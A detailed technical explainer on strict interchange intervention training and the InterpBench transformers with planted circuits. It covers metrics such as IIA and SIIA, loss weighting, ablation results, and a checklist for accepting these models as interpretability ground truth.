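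Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used a simulator of glucose and insulin as the high-level model. With a simplified version of the simulator, IIT lowered the average prediction error at all four time horizons, but the sample was too small for a significance test. They also warn that if the high-level model is wrong, IIT trains its mistakes into the network. This is a serious problem for a medical device but not for a test model, which only has to follow the chosen algorithm, even if that algorithm solves its task badly.

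### What an IIA of 100% guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss summed over all pairs is zero, the network and the algorithm agree on every swap of that variable. The proof assumes that the loss for a pair is never negative and is zero only if the network's answer matches the label, so a zero sum means that every answer matches. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, which means that we can predict the effect of any such swap from the algorithm alone. The result also covers the network's answers without a swap, because a swap changes nothing when the base and the source are the same input.

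An IIA of 100% over all pairs is enough for this, and it is a more realistic target than zero loss. After its single update, the "and" network agreed with the algorithm on all 32 swaps while its loss was still above zero.

However, checking all pairs is rarely possible, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample. With four possible tokens and sequences of length four, frac_prevs has 256 inputs and 65,536 ordered pairs. At length ten, it has about a million inputs and a trillion pairs. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they reached 100% on a validation set of between 4,000 and 24,000 inputs, one fifth the size of the training set.

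A network that scores perfectly on a sample may still fail in rare cases. If 4,000 independent random swaps all agree, we can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. The real bound could be slightly higher, because training stopped once the validation score was perfect, which favours networks that happen to do well on that validation set.

This estimate also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. The digit network trained without typed swaps had an IIA of 99.47% on its training data and 16.88% on the test data. InterpBench draws its training and validation inputs at random in the same way, so its scores don't measure how the models respond to swaps on other kinds of input. A researcher who tests a method on hand-picked sequences should measure IIA again on those sequences.

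The swaps behind these scores also change only one variable at a time, so a perfect IIA doesn't show what happens when several change at once. And because every swap involves only nodes in the alignment map, IIA can be perfect even when other nodes also affect the output.

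## Keeping the rest of the network out: strict interchange intervention training

Nodes outside the circuit can affect the output even when IIA is perfect. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-node network that should compute y = 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit.

### Two nodes that cancel

Suppose node A, the circuit's only node, computes 3x + 2. Outside the circuit, B computes x and C computes −x, and the network's output is the sum of all three nodes. B and C always cancel, so the network gives the right answer for every x. With base 1 and source 4, the swaps work out like this:

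| Node swapped | A | B | C | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |

IIT only swaps A, and that swap gives the right result for every base and source, so the network has perfect accuracy, perfect IIA and an IIT loss of zero. But swapping B alone changes the output from 5 to 8. A circuit discovery method that tests nodes by swapping them would correctly find that B and C affect the output, but this finding would count as a mistake under the answer key.

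Faults like this can easily arise in a transformer. All the heads add to the same residual stream, and before training each contributes something random. Gradient descent can remove an unwanted contribution or leave it in place and offset it with another head, and the IIT loss is the same either way.

### The strictness loss

SIIT's penalty for nodes outside the circuit is called the strictness loss. For an outside node V, Gupta and colleagues define it as follows:

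```
sum over pairs (b, s) of  Loss( y_b, Swap(L, b, s, V) )
```

Here y_b is the correct output for the base input. Swapping a node outside the circuit should not change the output, so this label doesn't require running the algorithm with a swap.

In the example, the squared error is (8 − 5)² = 9 for a swap of B and (2 − 5)² = 9 for a swap of C. Training can reduce both errors to zero. Suppose B computes βx and C computes −γx, where the weights β and γ both start at 1. When the source supplies B's value, the output is off by βx_s − γx_b. This can be zero by chance for a single pair, such as base 1 and source 4 when β = 1 and γ = 4. But it is zero for every pair only if β and γ are both zero, so a penalty over many pairs pushes both weights toward zero, where B and C no longer affect the output.

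Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) is the matching score. It measures how often the output stays the same when an outside node takes its value from the source:

```
SIIA = share of pairs (b, s) with  κ( Swap(L, b, s, V) ) = κ( L(b) )
```

If x can take ten equally likely values, the network with cancelling nodes has an accuracy of 100%, an IIA of 100% and an SIIA of 10%. Swapping B or C leaves the output unchanged only when the source equals the base, which is true of 10 of the 100 ordered pairs.

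Gupta and colleagues point out that the strictness loss still lets nodes outside the circuit contribute constants. Suppose the model should compute 3x + 2, but A computes only 3x and B, which is outside the circuit, always outputs 2. On input 1, swapping in A's output from input 4 gives 12 + 2 = 14, and swapping in B's gives 3 + 2 = 5. Both results are as required, so all the losses are zero even though part of the formula is computed outside the circuit. Replacing B's output with zero would change the answer from 5 to 3, which is one reason zero ablation of finished models can identify nodes that interchange interventions don't.

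As with IIA, the loss covers only inputs like those in the training data. If training uses values of x from 0 to 9, B could output 2 for all of them and something else when x is 50.

### The training loop

The original SIIT algorithm repeats three steps for each batch of base and source inputs:

1. Draw one variable of the algorithm, compute its IIT loss, multiply the loss by its weight and update the network.
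2. Draw one node outside the circuit and swap it in the network. Compare the output with the correct answer for the base, multiply this strictness loss by its weight and update the network again.
3. Run the network on the base without a swap and compare the output with the correct answer. Multiply this behaviour loss by its weight and update the network a third time.

Training stops when the network reaches its target scores or the budget runs out. Each swap takes two runs of the network, so the three steps need five runs in total, compared with one for ordinary training.

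For the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512. The learning rate controls the size of each update. They fixed the IIT and behaviour weights at 1 and chose the strictness weight separately for each task:

| Strictness weight | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 |

The model with a weight of 10 is frac_prevs. Its answers are fractions, so its squared errors are small, and the large weight might partly make up for that. This can't be the whole explanation, because Case 4 also outputs a fraction and has a weight of 0.4.

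The training times of one to eight hours are for a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. Many of the networks are tiny. The network that doubles each number has two layers, a four-dimensional residual stream and 384 weights in its heads and MLP layers, not counting biases, according to the benchmark's metadata on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Arcuschin, *Add new models*).

Larger models can take much longer. For *MIB*, a later benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of the simplified indirect-object model, the same size as the InterpBench model. After they searched for good loss weights, training the final model took 70 hours on one H100, a faster card than the A6000. They kept the three losses but used batches of sentences with different lengths, and it isn't clear how much of the extra time this explains.

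SIIT doesn't require InterpBench's architecture. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from compiled models and uses this kind of training to produce new networks that follow the same program but differ internally. These networks have two to six layers, two to eight attention heads and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions. The new network only needs at least as many layers and heads as the compiled one.

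### From three updates to one

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who also wrote the bracket algorithm, revised the training method in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. They were concerned that the original algorithm updates the network three times per batch. Each update uses a different loss, so training moves towards three different minima in turn. Adding up the losses and updating once would give training a single objective.

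Gupta and colleagues had tried this and got worse results. Anders and Garriga-Alonso got worse results too, as long as they kept Adam's default settings. They suspected that the problem was Adam's memory of earlier gradients. A gradient, g, gives the direction and steepness of the change in the loss for each weight. Leaving out some small corrections, Adam updates each weight as follows:

```
m = β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
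v = β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
weight = weight − (learning rate)·m / √v
```

The average gradient, m, sets the direction of the step. The average squared gradient, v, shrinks the step for weights whose gradients have recently been large. The two betas set how quickly past gradients lose influence on these averages. After 100 updates, a squared gradient keeps about 90% of its original influence on v with the default β2 of 0.999, but less than 0.003% with a β2 of 0.9.

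Under the default setting, one unusually large gradient can therefore keep a weight's steps small for hundreds of updates. Such gradients seem likely here, because each batch tests different nodes. Anders and Garriga-Alonso lowered β2 to 0.9 and left β1 at its default of 0.9, and training with a single summed loss then worked. Their explanation is a guess, but Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the 69 models they added later and say that it made training more stable.

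The revision also changed several other settings. The batch size, loss weights and stopping point listed in the table for the later models come from training records. Arcuschin published ten of these records, and an earlier upload with the same title has twelve more.

| | 16 main models | 69 later models |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | Three, one for each loss | One, for the summed loss |
| Adam's betas | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
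| Learning rate | 0.001 | Falls from 0.001 to 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 512 | 256 |
| IIT weight | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour weight | 1 | 0.4 |
| Strictness weight | 0.4 to 10 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Outside nodes swapped | One at a time | Each with probability 1/2 |
| Training stops at | 100% | 99.9% |

Anders and Garriga-Alonso chose weights of 1 for the IIT loss and 0.4 for each of the other two. The behaviour and strictness losses both reward the right answer for the base input, but the behaviour loss lets the network use all its nodes, while the strictness loss makes it answer without relying on the outside ones. Anders and Garriga-Alonso gave the IIT loss more weight than the other two combined because following the algorithm under swaps is the hardest part of the training.

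They also made the stopping test stricter. Previously, each validation batch tested the IIA of only one node, so a network whose circuit had several nodes could reach 100% IIA when some of them had hardly been tested. The revised test swaps every node of the circuit in turn and averages the results.

In Geiger and colleagues' version of IIT, corrections flow back through the source run. Another setting in the records, named "detach while caching", seems to stop this. If so, a swap trains the rest of the network to respond correctly to the swapped node's value, and the node's own weights change only when the network runs with that node unswapped.

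### Nodes that cover for each other

The original algorithm swaps one node outside the circuit at a time, leaving the others intact. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worry that a network could exploit this. They imagine a network with three attention heads and an MLP layer, where one head and the MLP layer form the circuit. The two spare heads might both do the same job as the circuit's head. The MLP layer could then compare the heads' outputs with the input and discard whichever one doesn't fit. Swapping either spare head would not change the network's output, even though both take part in the computation.

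This is a form of backup behaviour, and we can build a simple case of it by changing the earlier example. Let B and C both compute x, and let the final step read x directly from the residual stream. Suppose it outputs

```
A − (B − x)·(C − x)
```

With base 1 and source 4, swapping only B gives 5 − 3 × 0 = 5, and swapping only C also gives 5, because the product is zero as long as either one keeps its normal value. Swapping A gives 14, as it should. The network therefore passes every test in the original algorithm. But if we swap B and C together, the output is 5 − 3 × 3 = −4.

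The revised strictness loss picks each outside node with probability 1/2 and swaps all the chosen nodes at once. With two outside nodes, B and C, there are four equally likely cases: neither, only B, only C, or both. Swapping both gives a squared error of 9² = 81, so the average penalty is 81/4 = 20.25.

Joint swaps can also hide a fault. In the network where B computes x and C computes −x, swapping both gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which is correct. Only the two cases that swap a single node now produce an error, so the average penalty falls from 9 to 4.5.

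This drop happens because the example is small. The frac_prevs network has eight outside nodes. If two of them cancelled in this way, the original algorithm would pick one of the two only a quarter of the time, for an average penalty of 2.25. The average penalty under the revised loss would still be 4.5, because the chance of swapping exactly one of two given nodes is always 1/2.

| Fault, with base 1 and source 4 | Outside nodes | Average penalty, one node at a time | Average penalty, random subsets |
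|---|---|---|---|
| B and C cancel | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| B and C cancel | 8 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| B and C cover for each other | 2 or 8 | 0 | 20.25 |

If the training always swapped all the outside nodes together, the penalty for cancelling nodes would be zero. Swapping random subsets catches both faults, but it is less likely to catch backups that involve many nodes. If the output changes only when five particular nodes all take the source's values, the training swaps all five in only one step out of 32. The training also never swaps a circuit node and an outside node in the same run, so it wouldn't penalize a fault that appears only when both are swapped.

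Anders and Garriga-Alonso say their worry is speculative, so random subsets are best seen as a precaution. They also leave open whether SIIT does what its users want, and ask which tests would show that the unused nodes contribute nothing meaningful.

### How training goes wrong

SIIT combines three losses, and weighting them poorly lowers its scores. Gupta and colleagues varied the strictness weight on four randomly chosen tasks, keeping the other two weights at 1 and training for at most ten epochs, or passes through the training data. On average, accuracy, IIA and SIIA were all highest with a strictness weight of 0.5. Lower weights reduced SIIA, as expected, because they penalize the use of outside nodes less. Higher weights reduced IIA, probably because the strictness loss always rewards the base input's answer, while a swap inside the circuit often has to change that answer. Scores dropped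 by up to 20% when the weight was too low and by up to 10% when it was too high.

The best strictness weight also depends on the task, as does how much the results vary by chance. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained networks on seven tasks for 20 epochs, using ten random seeds for each strictness weight. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial parameters. The scores had a standard deviation of at most one percentage point on some tasks and four or five on others. Gupta and colleagues also report average standard deviations of 8.07 points for SIIA, 9.37 for IIA and 7.04 for accuracy, which are too large to be averages of the smaller figures unless they also include differences between strictness weights.

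Both experiments were short, and some networks in the second had not reached 100% by the end. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily networks start to learn than of how well they would do after longer training. Still, one failed run is weak evidence that a network can't learn an algorithm, because another seed or weight might work.

Arcuschin's training records suggest that the later models needed this kind of trial and error. All twelve records in the earlier upload have a strictness weight of 0.4 and seed 67. Of the ten in the later upload, six have a weight of 1 and seed 67, and four have a weight of 0.7 and seed 92. The most likely explanation is that training on these ten tasks failed with the first settings and succeeded with others. If so, the released models are the successes from a larger number of attempts.

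According to the records, training could run for up to 1,000 epochs but stopped early at 99.9%, which explains why so many of the later models fall slightly short of perfect scores. Only nine of the 69 models reach 100% on accuracy, IIA and SIIA after rounding. Stopping short of 100% may be an advantage, since training to 100% may have caused the very small gradients mentioned earlier.

Only one model missed the 99.9% mark: Case 7, which counts how often each token occurs in the input, has an SIIA of 99.623%. Because SIIA is an average, a high score is still possible when one node has a larger fault. If a network had eight outside nodes and each counted equally, this score could mean that seven of them have no effect and the eighth changes the output about 3% of the time.

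The clearest evidence of how often training fails comes from outside the benchmark. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same SIIT procedure to 30 further candidates from TracrBench to get more models with known circuits. They then reloaded each trained network from its saved weights and checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on inputs unseen in training.

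| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Passed the check | 8 |
| Failed the check | 21 |
| Program didn't compile within the time limit | 1 |

So only 8 of the 29 candidates that compiled (28%) gave a usable model. Tan and colleagues don't explain why the other 21 failed. The tasks may have been harder than average, because InterpBench already contained most of TracrBench's simple ones, and they may have needed different seeds or loss weights. A problem with saving and reloading the networks could also have caused the failures. The success rate is therefore a rough guide to how often the procedure works on new programs, but it doesn't measure the limits of SIIT.

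The check is also basic. It only compares outputs, so the network with cancelling nodes would pass it. The eight models that passed still need tests of IIA and SIIA before anyone can rely on their circuits. Tan and colleagues had to exclude one of the released InterpBench models as defective, so being in the published benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model is sound.

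## Checking that the network uses the intended circuit

Gupta and colleagues require that swapping circuit nodes in a finished model has the effect the algorithm predicts, and that swapping other nodes has no effect. They consider the first condition met because all their main models reached 100% IIA on the validation data. To test the second, they measured the influence of every node.

### Measuring a node's influence

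The first measure is the node effect, averaged over many pairs of inputs. For one pair:

```
effect(V, b, s) = 1 if Swap(L, b, s, V) ≠ y_b, otherwise 0
```

For the two main tasks that output a number, Cases 3 and 4, a swap counts only if it changes the output by 0.05 or more.

A node outside the circuit should have an effect of 0, but a circuit node needn't have an effect of 1, because the algorithm may give the same answer after a swap. In Case 21, which extracts the unique tokens, the effects of the circuit nodes range from 0.13 to 1.00. To judge a circuit node, we need to compare its effect with that of its counterpart in the compiled model.

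Node effect misses any influence too weak to change the answer. The second measure, normalized KL divergence, can pick this up for tasks with a fixed set of answers:

```
            KL(Swap(L, b, s, V), y_b) − KL(L(b), y_b)
d(V, b, s) = ─────────────────────────────────────────
                  KL(L(s), y_b) − KL(L(b), y_b)
```

KL divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer. With one correct answer, it equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to that answer. A normalized value of 0 means the swap did no harm, and 1 means it did as much harm as replacing the whole input with the source.

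Suppose the network gives the base input's correct answer a probability of 0.98 on the base input, 0.60 after the swap and 0.02 on the source input. That answer is still the most likely after the swap, so the node effect is 0. The normalized divergence is (0.51 − 0.02)/(3.91 − 0.02) = 0.13, which shows that the node has some influence. The normalized divergence becomes unstable when the base and source inputs have the same correct answer, because the denominator is then close to zero.

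### What the strictness loss achieves

To isolate the contribution of the strictness loss, Gupta and colleagues also trained IIT models with the same settings but a strictness weight of 0. On seven randomly chosen tasks, outside nodes consistently had high effects in the IIT models and low effects in the SIIT and compiled models. Results were similar on five tasks when measured by normalized KL divergence. The SIIT models didn't match the compiled ones exactly on this measure, but an exact match wasn't expected, because Tracr only ensures that the correct answer gets the highest probability and doesn't tune the probabilities themselves. In a node-by-node comparison across all 16 main tasks, several outside nodes had much larger effects under IIT than under SIIT.

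In the SIIT models, the largest effect of any node outside the circuit rounds to 0.00 in 12 of the 16 tasks. It is 0.01 in two others, 0.04 in Case 21 and 0.09 in Case 3. In 11 of the 16 tasks, every circuit node has an effect of 1.00. In the indirect-object model, nodes inside the circuit have effects of at least 0.48, and nodes outside it have effects of at most 0.001.

The separation fails only in Case 8, because one of its circuit nodes is idle. Case 3 has a smaller problem, an outside effect of 0.09. Since its SIIA was 100% on the validation data, this effect suggests that either training allowed errors larger than 0.05 or the test inputs exposed a fault that the validation inputs didn't.

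These results are strong evidence against IIT but weaker evidence for SIIT. If a network answers every base input correctly, the effect of a node outside the circuit is 1 minus its SIIA, so the test measures what SIIT training already optimized. The test does show that the result holds on new inputs of the same kind. To learn more, we need interventions that the training didn't use.

### Averaging or zeroing one node

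Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with mean ablation and zero ablation. When they mean-ablated single nodes, the effects of nodes outside the circuit were almost the same as under swaps, with a maximum of 0.09 in Case 3. The circuit nodes had smaller effects than under swaps, but their effects were still clearly larger than those of the outside nodes, except for the idle node in Case 8.

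Zero ablation gave a less clear result. The first two columns of numbers below show the effects of zeroing one node at a time. The last two show the network's accuracy after intervening on all the outside nodes at once.

| Case and task | Effects of circuit nodes | Largest effect of an outside node | Accuracy, all outside nodes averaged | Accuracy, all outside nodes zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
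| 3, fraction of "x" | 0.72–0.97 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| 4, difference of bracket fractions | 0.82–0.98 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| 8, identity | 0.35 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| 11, counts by word length | 0.78–0.79 | 0.11 | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| 13, trend of numbers | 0.17–0.80 | 0.00 | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| 18, rare, common or frequent | 0.04–0.55 | 0.11 | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| 19, consecutive duplicates | 0.30–0.35 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
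| 20, spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 21, unique tokens | 0.00–0.82 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| 26, cascading repeats | 0.15 | 0.01 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 29, abbreviations | 0.62 | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| 33, odd or even length | 0.30 | 0.00 | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| 34, vowels to consonants | 0.44 | 0.00 | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| 35, alternating capitals | 0.49 | 0.00 | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| 36, emoji sentiment | 0.29 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
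| 37, reversed words | 0.54 | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |

In half of the models, zeroing a node outside the circuit never changed the answer. In four others (Cases 4, 18, 20 and 21), at least one outside node had a larger effect than a circuit node. Case 4 is by far the worst, with a median effect of 0.75 for outside nodes and a quarter of them at 0.96 or more. Anyone who identified this circuit by zeroing nodes would include many that are outside the intended circuit.

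Case 20 has the opposite problem. Swapping its only circuit node changes the answer, but zeroing that node doesn't. The information must therefore reach the output by a second route, either directly from the input through the residual stream or through nodes outside the circuit. A plausible explanation is that this route is weaker, so the circuit node overrides it when swapped but leaves it to determine the answer when zeroed. SIIT wouldn't remove such a backup, because it never disables a circuit node and swaps outside nodes in the same run.

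### Constant contributions

Some of these zero-ablation effects may come from the constants that the strictness loss allows. We can write the output of an outside node on input x as c + v(x), where c is its average and v(x) is the part that varies. On base input b, the three interventions replace c + v(b) with different values:

| Intervention | New value |
|---|---|
| Swap with source s | c + v(s) |
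| Mean ablation | c |
| Zero ablation | 0 |

If v is always zero, swaps and mean ablation change nothing, but zero ablation removes the constant c, which plays the same role as the 2 in the earlier example of 3x + 2.

A circuit can still correctly describe how information flows from input to output when there is a constant. But the constant makes the model unsuitable for scoring a method that relies on zero ablation, because the method could correctly detect a dependence that the answer key omits.

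Gupta and colleagues looked for signs that constant outputs explain the large zero-ablation effects. They report that most of the nodes outside the circuit with these effects have small outputs that vary little. But their example, an attention head in the last layer of Case 3 with an effect of 0.42, doesn't clearly show this. Its average output size is 1.51 ± 0.55, a variation of more than a third. They also mention an MLP layer in Case 11 as an exception that needs more study, though its figures are similar (1.33 ± 0.55). They normalized the Case 11 figure and may not have normalized the Case 3 figure, so the two may not be comparable.

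### Removing everything outside the circuit

If the network relies only on the intended circuit, it should still perform its task when every node outside the circuit takes its average value. Cases 20 and 36 pass this test perfectly, but accuracy is 0.0% in Case 3, 52.5% in Case 4 and 63.2% in Case 8. The 14 tasks with a fixed set of answers average 86% accuracy under this joint mean ablation and 80% under joint zero ablation.

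Several of these drops occur in models where no single outside node seemed to matter. In Case 26, zeroing one outside node changes at most about 1% of the answers, but averaging them all makes 36% of the answers wrong. Many small contributions could add up to this. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 point higher than the next-best answer, and each of eight outside nodes contributes 0.2 points to that lead on every input. Averaging one node might reduce the lead to 0.8 and leave the answer unchanged. Averaging all eight would remove 1.6 points, and the model would give the wrong answer.

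Swapping a single node wouldn't reveal this either. If the swapped node now favoured the rival by 0.2 points, the lead would fall from 1 to 0.6. The cross-entropy loss somewhat discourages such nodes, but the 16 main models used single swaps, and with single swaps a network can reach an SIIA of 100% while still containing all eight.

### How wrong Case 3 becomes

An accuracy of 0.0% sounds like a total failure, but it depends on the tolerance of 0.05. Gupta and colleagues also measured how many outputs of the frac_prevs network stay within larger distances of the original when every outside node takes its average value:

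| Tolerance | Outputs within it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

The correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, so these errors are large. At a tolerance of 0.5, a network that answered 0.5 every time would score 100%. Accuracy at the wider tolerances is therefore weak evidence about whether the circuit still works.

A network that gave the same answer at every position could beat both the 28.9% score at a tolerance of 0.1 and the ablated network's 84.1% at a tolerance of 0.25. In sequences of four tokens drawn uniformly from four symbols, one of which is "x", the correct fraction is exactly 0 at 51% of positions, so always answering 0 would score at least 51% at either tolerance. Always answering 0.25 would be within 0.25 of the correct value 87% of the time. The real test inputs may have a different mix of tokens, but a score of 84.1% is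 still weak evidence that the ablated network computes the fraction.

The circuit may still be counting correctly. Almost no output is within 0.05 of the original, which suggests that many outputs have shifted by a similar amount, since errors scattered around zero would probably leave more of them that close. If all of them were 0.15 too high, for example, the network would still be counting correctly, and subtracting 0.15 would restore its accuracy. The tolerance curve doesn't show whether the outputs have shifted like this or the network has stopped counting, but plotting the ablated outputs against the original ones would.

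### Do the ablations themselves cause the errors?

Gupta and colleagues defend the circuits by arguing that averaging or zeroing many nodes at once can push the network's activations (its internal values) outside their usual range. A circuit may then fail because it receives inputs it never gets in normal use. They expect realistic models to have the same problem. They add that numerical tasks are more sensitive because a small shift can exceed the allowed error, whereas a model choosing from a fixed set of answers changes its output only if another answer scores higher. They concede that the zero-ablation results may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true".

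The defence is reasonable for zero ablation. Geng and colleagues also compared ablation methods on ten later InterpBench models. In Case 93, which swaps neighbouring elements, they compared the answer key with altered circuits. The worse circuit scored higher in 1.1% of comparisons under resampling and in 71.7% under zero ablation, where it reproduced 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. The test favours resampling, but a difference this large still suggests that zeroing disrupts the circuit itself. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work which found that such scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

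The defence is much weaker for mean ablation. According to Gupta and colleagues, the strictness loss makes the outside nodes constant on inputs like those in training. A constant node's average is its normal value, so replacing all such nodes with their averages would leave every activation unchanged and within its usual range. The drops in Cases 3, 4, 8 and 26 therefore suggest that some outside nodes do vary with the input, and that removing all their variation at once affects the output. The sensitivity of numerical tasks also cannot explain the drops in Cases 8 and 26, because those tasks have fixed answers.

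The defence could still be partly right if an outside node outputs a different constant at each position, regardless of the tokens. A swap would preserve these constants, but an average taken over all positions would replace them with a single value. Repeating the test with a separate average for each position would show whether this explains the result.

A better test is to resample all the nodes outside the circuit together, because every node then takes a value it actually has on some input. Geng and colleagues did this for their ten models, using 100 test inputs per task and three source inputs for each. With only the circuit intact, the networks gave the same answers as before in 97.33% to 100% of cases. This is good evidence that most of the computation happens in the intended circuit. It doesn't show the same for the 16 main models, because all ten belong to the later batch, whose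 training included joint swaps of this kind. The ten were also the largest circuits with fixed answers that passed a conversion check, so they include no numerical tasks.

### The labels stop at whole heads

Even if a model passes all these tests, its answer key refers only to whole attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head compares queries with keys to decide which positions to attend to, and copies information from the values. Gupta and colleagues explain that SIIT doesn't constrain how a head divides its work among these three inputs.

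Suppose the task is to say whether an "x" has appeared so far, and an MLP layer marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. A head in one network could attend evenly to all positions so far and average the marks, which gives a result above zero exactly when an "x" has appeared. A head in another network could use the marks to attend almost entirely to marked positions, if there are any, and copy the mark. The marks enter both heads through their values, but they also enter the second head through its keys. Swapping the MLP layer or the whole head gives the right result in both networks, so training could produce either one.

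The compiled model specifies these paths, but training doesn't force the new network to preserve them. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as found if a method identifies any of its three inputs. Without this rule, a method could lose points for correctly describing a path that the network uses but the program doesn't.

Coarse labels also make many answer keys identical. Tan and colleagues examined 84 of the models and found that 56 of them shared eight circuits after this merging. Testing a method on all 56 therefore checks it against only eight different answers, even though the models' weights differ.

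SIIT swaps nodes, so it never separately tests the connections between them, although a wrong connection will often show up in a node swap. Geng and colleagues warn that copying only the connections listed in the answer key can omit contributions that the circuit's nodes normally make. They instead kept every outgoing connection of each circuit node, then checked that the circuit behaved as it did when they intervened on whole nodes.

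### Does a planted model have a unique circuit?

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Formal methods come closest. Some use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, and others find circuits that provably match the network over a whole region of inputs. Both currently work only on small models. They also prove facts about the behaviour of a network or circuit, so a different circuit might satisfy the same proof. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits in practice are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

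*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of why it is hard to check which circuit a network uses. The network's input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we zero either node, the network still gets every answer right through the other. A and B are therefore equally accurate circuits of equal size, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't help us choose between them. Intervening on one node at a time shows that a complete account has to include both, because setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output.

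SIIT uses interventions of this kind, which protects planted models from the simplest form of the problem. If researchers planted only A, the strictness loss would penalize B, because swapping in B's value from input 1 changes the answer to input 0. Once training has stopped swaps of nodes outside the circuit, alone or in combination, from changing the output, and every circuit node has an effect, the circuit is the only set of nodes whose swaps matter.

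This uniqueness depends on the kind of intervention. In the example, swapping shows that A and B both matter, while zeroing either one has no effect, which suggests that neither matters. Similarly, the only circuit node in Case 20 matters under swaps but not under zeroing. An InterpBench answer key is best read as the set of nodes that matter when we swap values between inputs like those in training. A method that uses another definition of a circuit could disagree with the key without being wrong.

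Knowing the right set of nodes also doesn't prove that they follow the planted algorithm step by step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that IIA doesn't fully implement causal abstraction, which would require the algorithm to account for all the states of the network. SIIT partly addresses this by testing the nodes that IIT ignores, but it still evaluates every swap only by the final output. The earlier example of a network that averages before it picks out "x" would therefore still pass.

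The problem is therefore smaller for planted models than for natural ones, where we may not know which components to include. In a well-trained planted model we know this, at least for swaps on familiar inputs, and are instead uncertain about what happens inside each component.

### A checklist for accepting a model as ground truth

1. Reload the released weights and compare the outputs with the program's on new inputs. Most of the models that Tan and colleagues trained failed at this step.
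2. Measure IIA separately for each circuit node, using the kind of inputs on which the interpretability method will run.
3. Compare the effect of each circuit node with that of its counterpart in the compiled model. If a node has no effect in either, as may be true in Case 8, remove it from the answer key.
4. Look at the largest effect of any outside node as well as the average, and use normalized KL divergence to find influences too weak to change an answer.
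5. Resample all the outside nodes together, then random subsets of them. Decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable.
6. Set all the outside nodes to their averages, with a separate average for each position. A large drop in accuracy suggests that they carry information the circuit needs.
7. Zero the nodes one at a time and all together. If this gives a different circuit from swapping, don't use the model to score methods that rely on zero ablation.
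8. If the output is a number, report the typical size of the errors and compare it with the error of the best constant answer.
9. Score methods only on distinctions that the training enforced. For the current InterpBench models, this means whole heads and MLP layers, and for the indirect-object model, whole layers.

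## Measuring how natural the weights and activations are

A network can pass every check on that list and still, like compiled models, look unlike anything ordinary training produces. The evidence that SIIT models look more natural is much more limited than the evidence for their circuits.

### What gives compiled models away

Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, its activations are nearly as sparse, and it has no superposition. In the "x"-counting model, at most five of the 14 dimensions are non-zero at any position: those for the token, the position, a constant 1, the mark and the fraction.

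By default, Lindner and colleagues multiply the attention scores by 100 to reproduce RASP's all-or-nothing attention. They also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that language models usually include.

This regularity makes compiled weights easy to read. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to translate compiled weights back into RASP, using about 533,000 randomly generated programs. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its translations matched the original code exactly, and 73% computed the same function. But Thurnherr and Riesen say that trained weights, unlike compiled ones, are dense and have no visible structure, which is an obstacle to any practical use.

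### Compressing a compiled model

When Lindner and colleagues compressed the "x"-counting model to make it more realistic, the single matrix they trained, W, had one row for each original dimension and one column for each new one. Every component writes to the stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W:

```
compressed stream   =  original stream · W
what a layer reads  =  compressed stream · Wᵀ
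```

The training loss gave equal weight to errors in the final output and to the squared differences from the original layer outputs. Each run took one to four hours on two processor cores.

The compression did produce superposition. When Lindner and colleagues reduced the model to eight dimensions, W dropped the codes for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need. The mark, the fraction and the code for "x" got mostly separate dimensions. The position codes had overlapping directions, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. The mark and the code for "x" also overlapped somewhat, since they carry almost the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions with the most variation, didn't preserve the useful variables this way.

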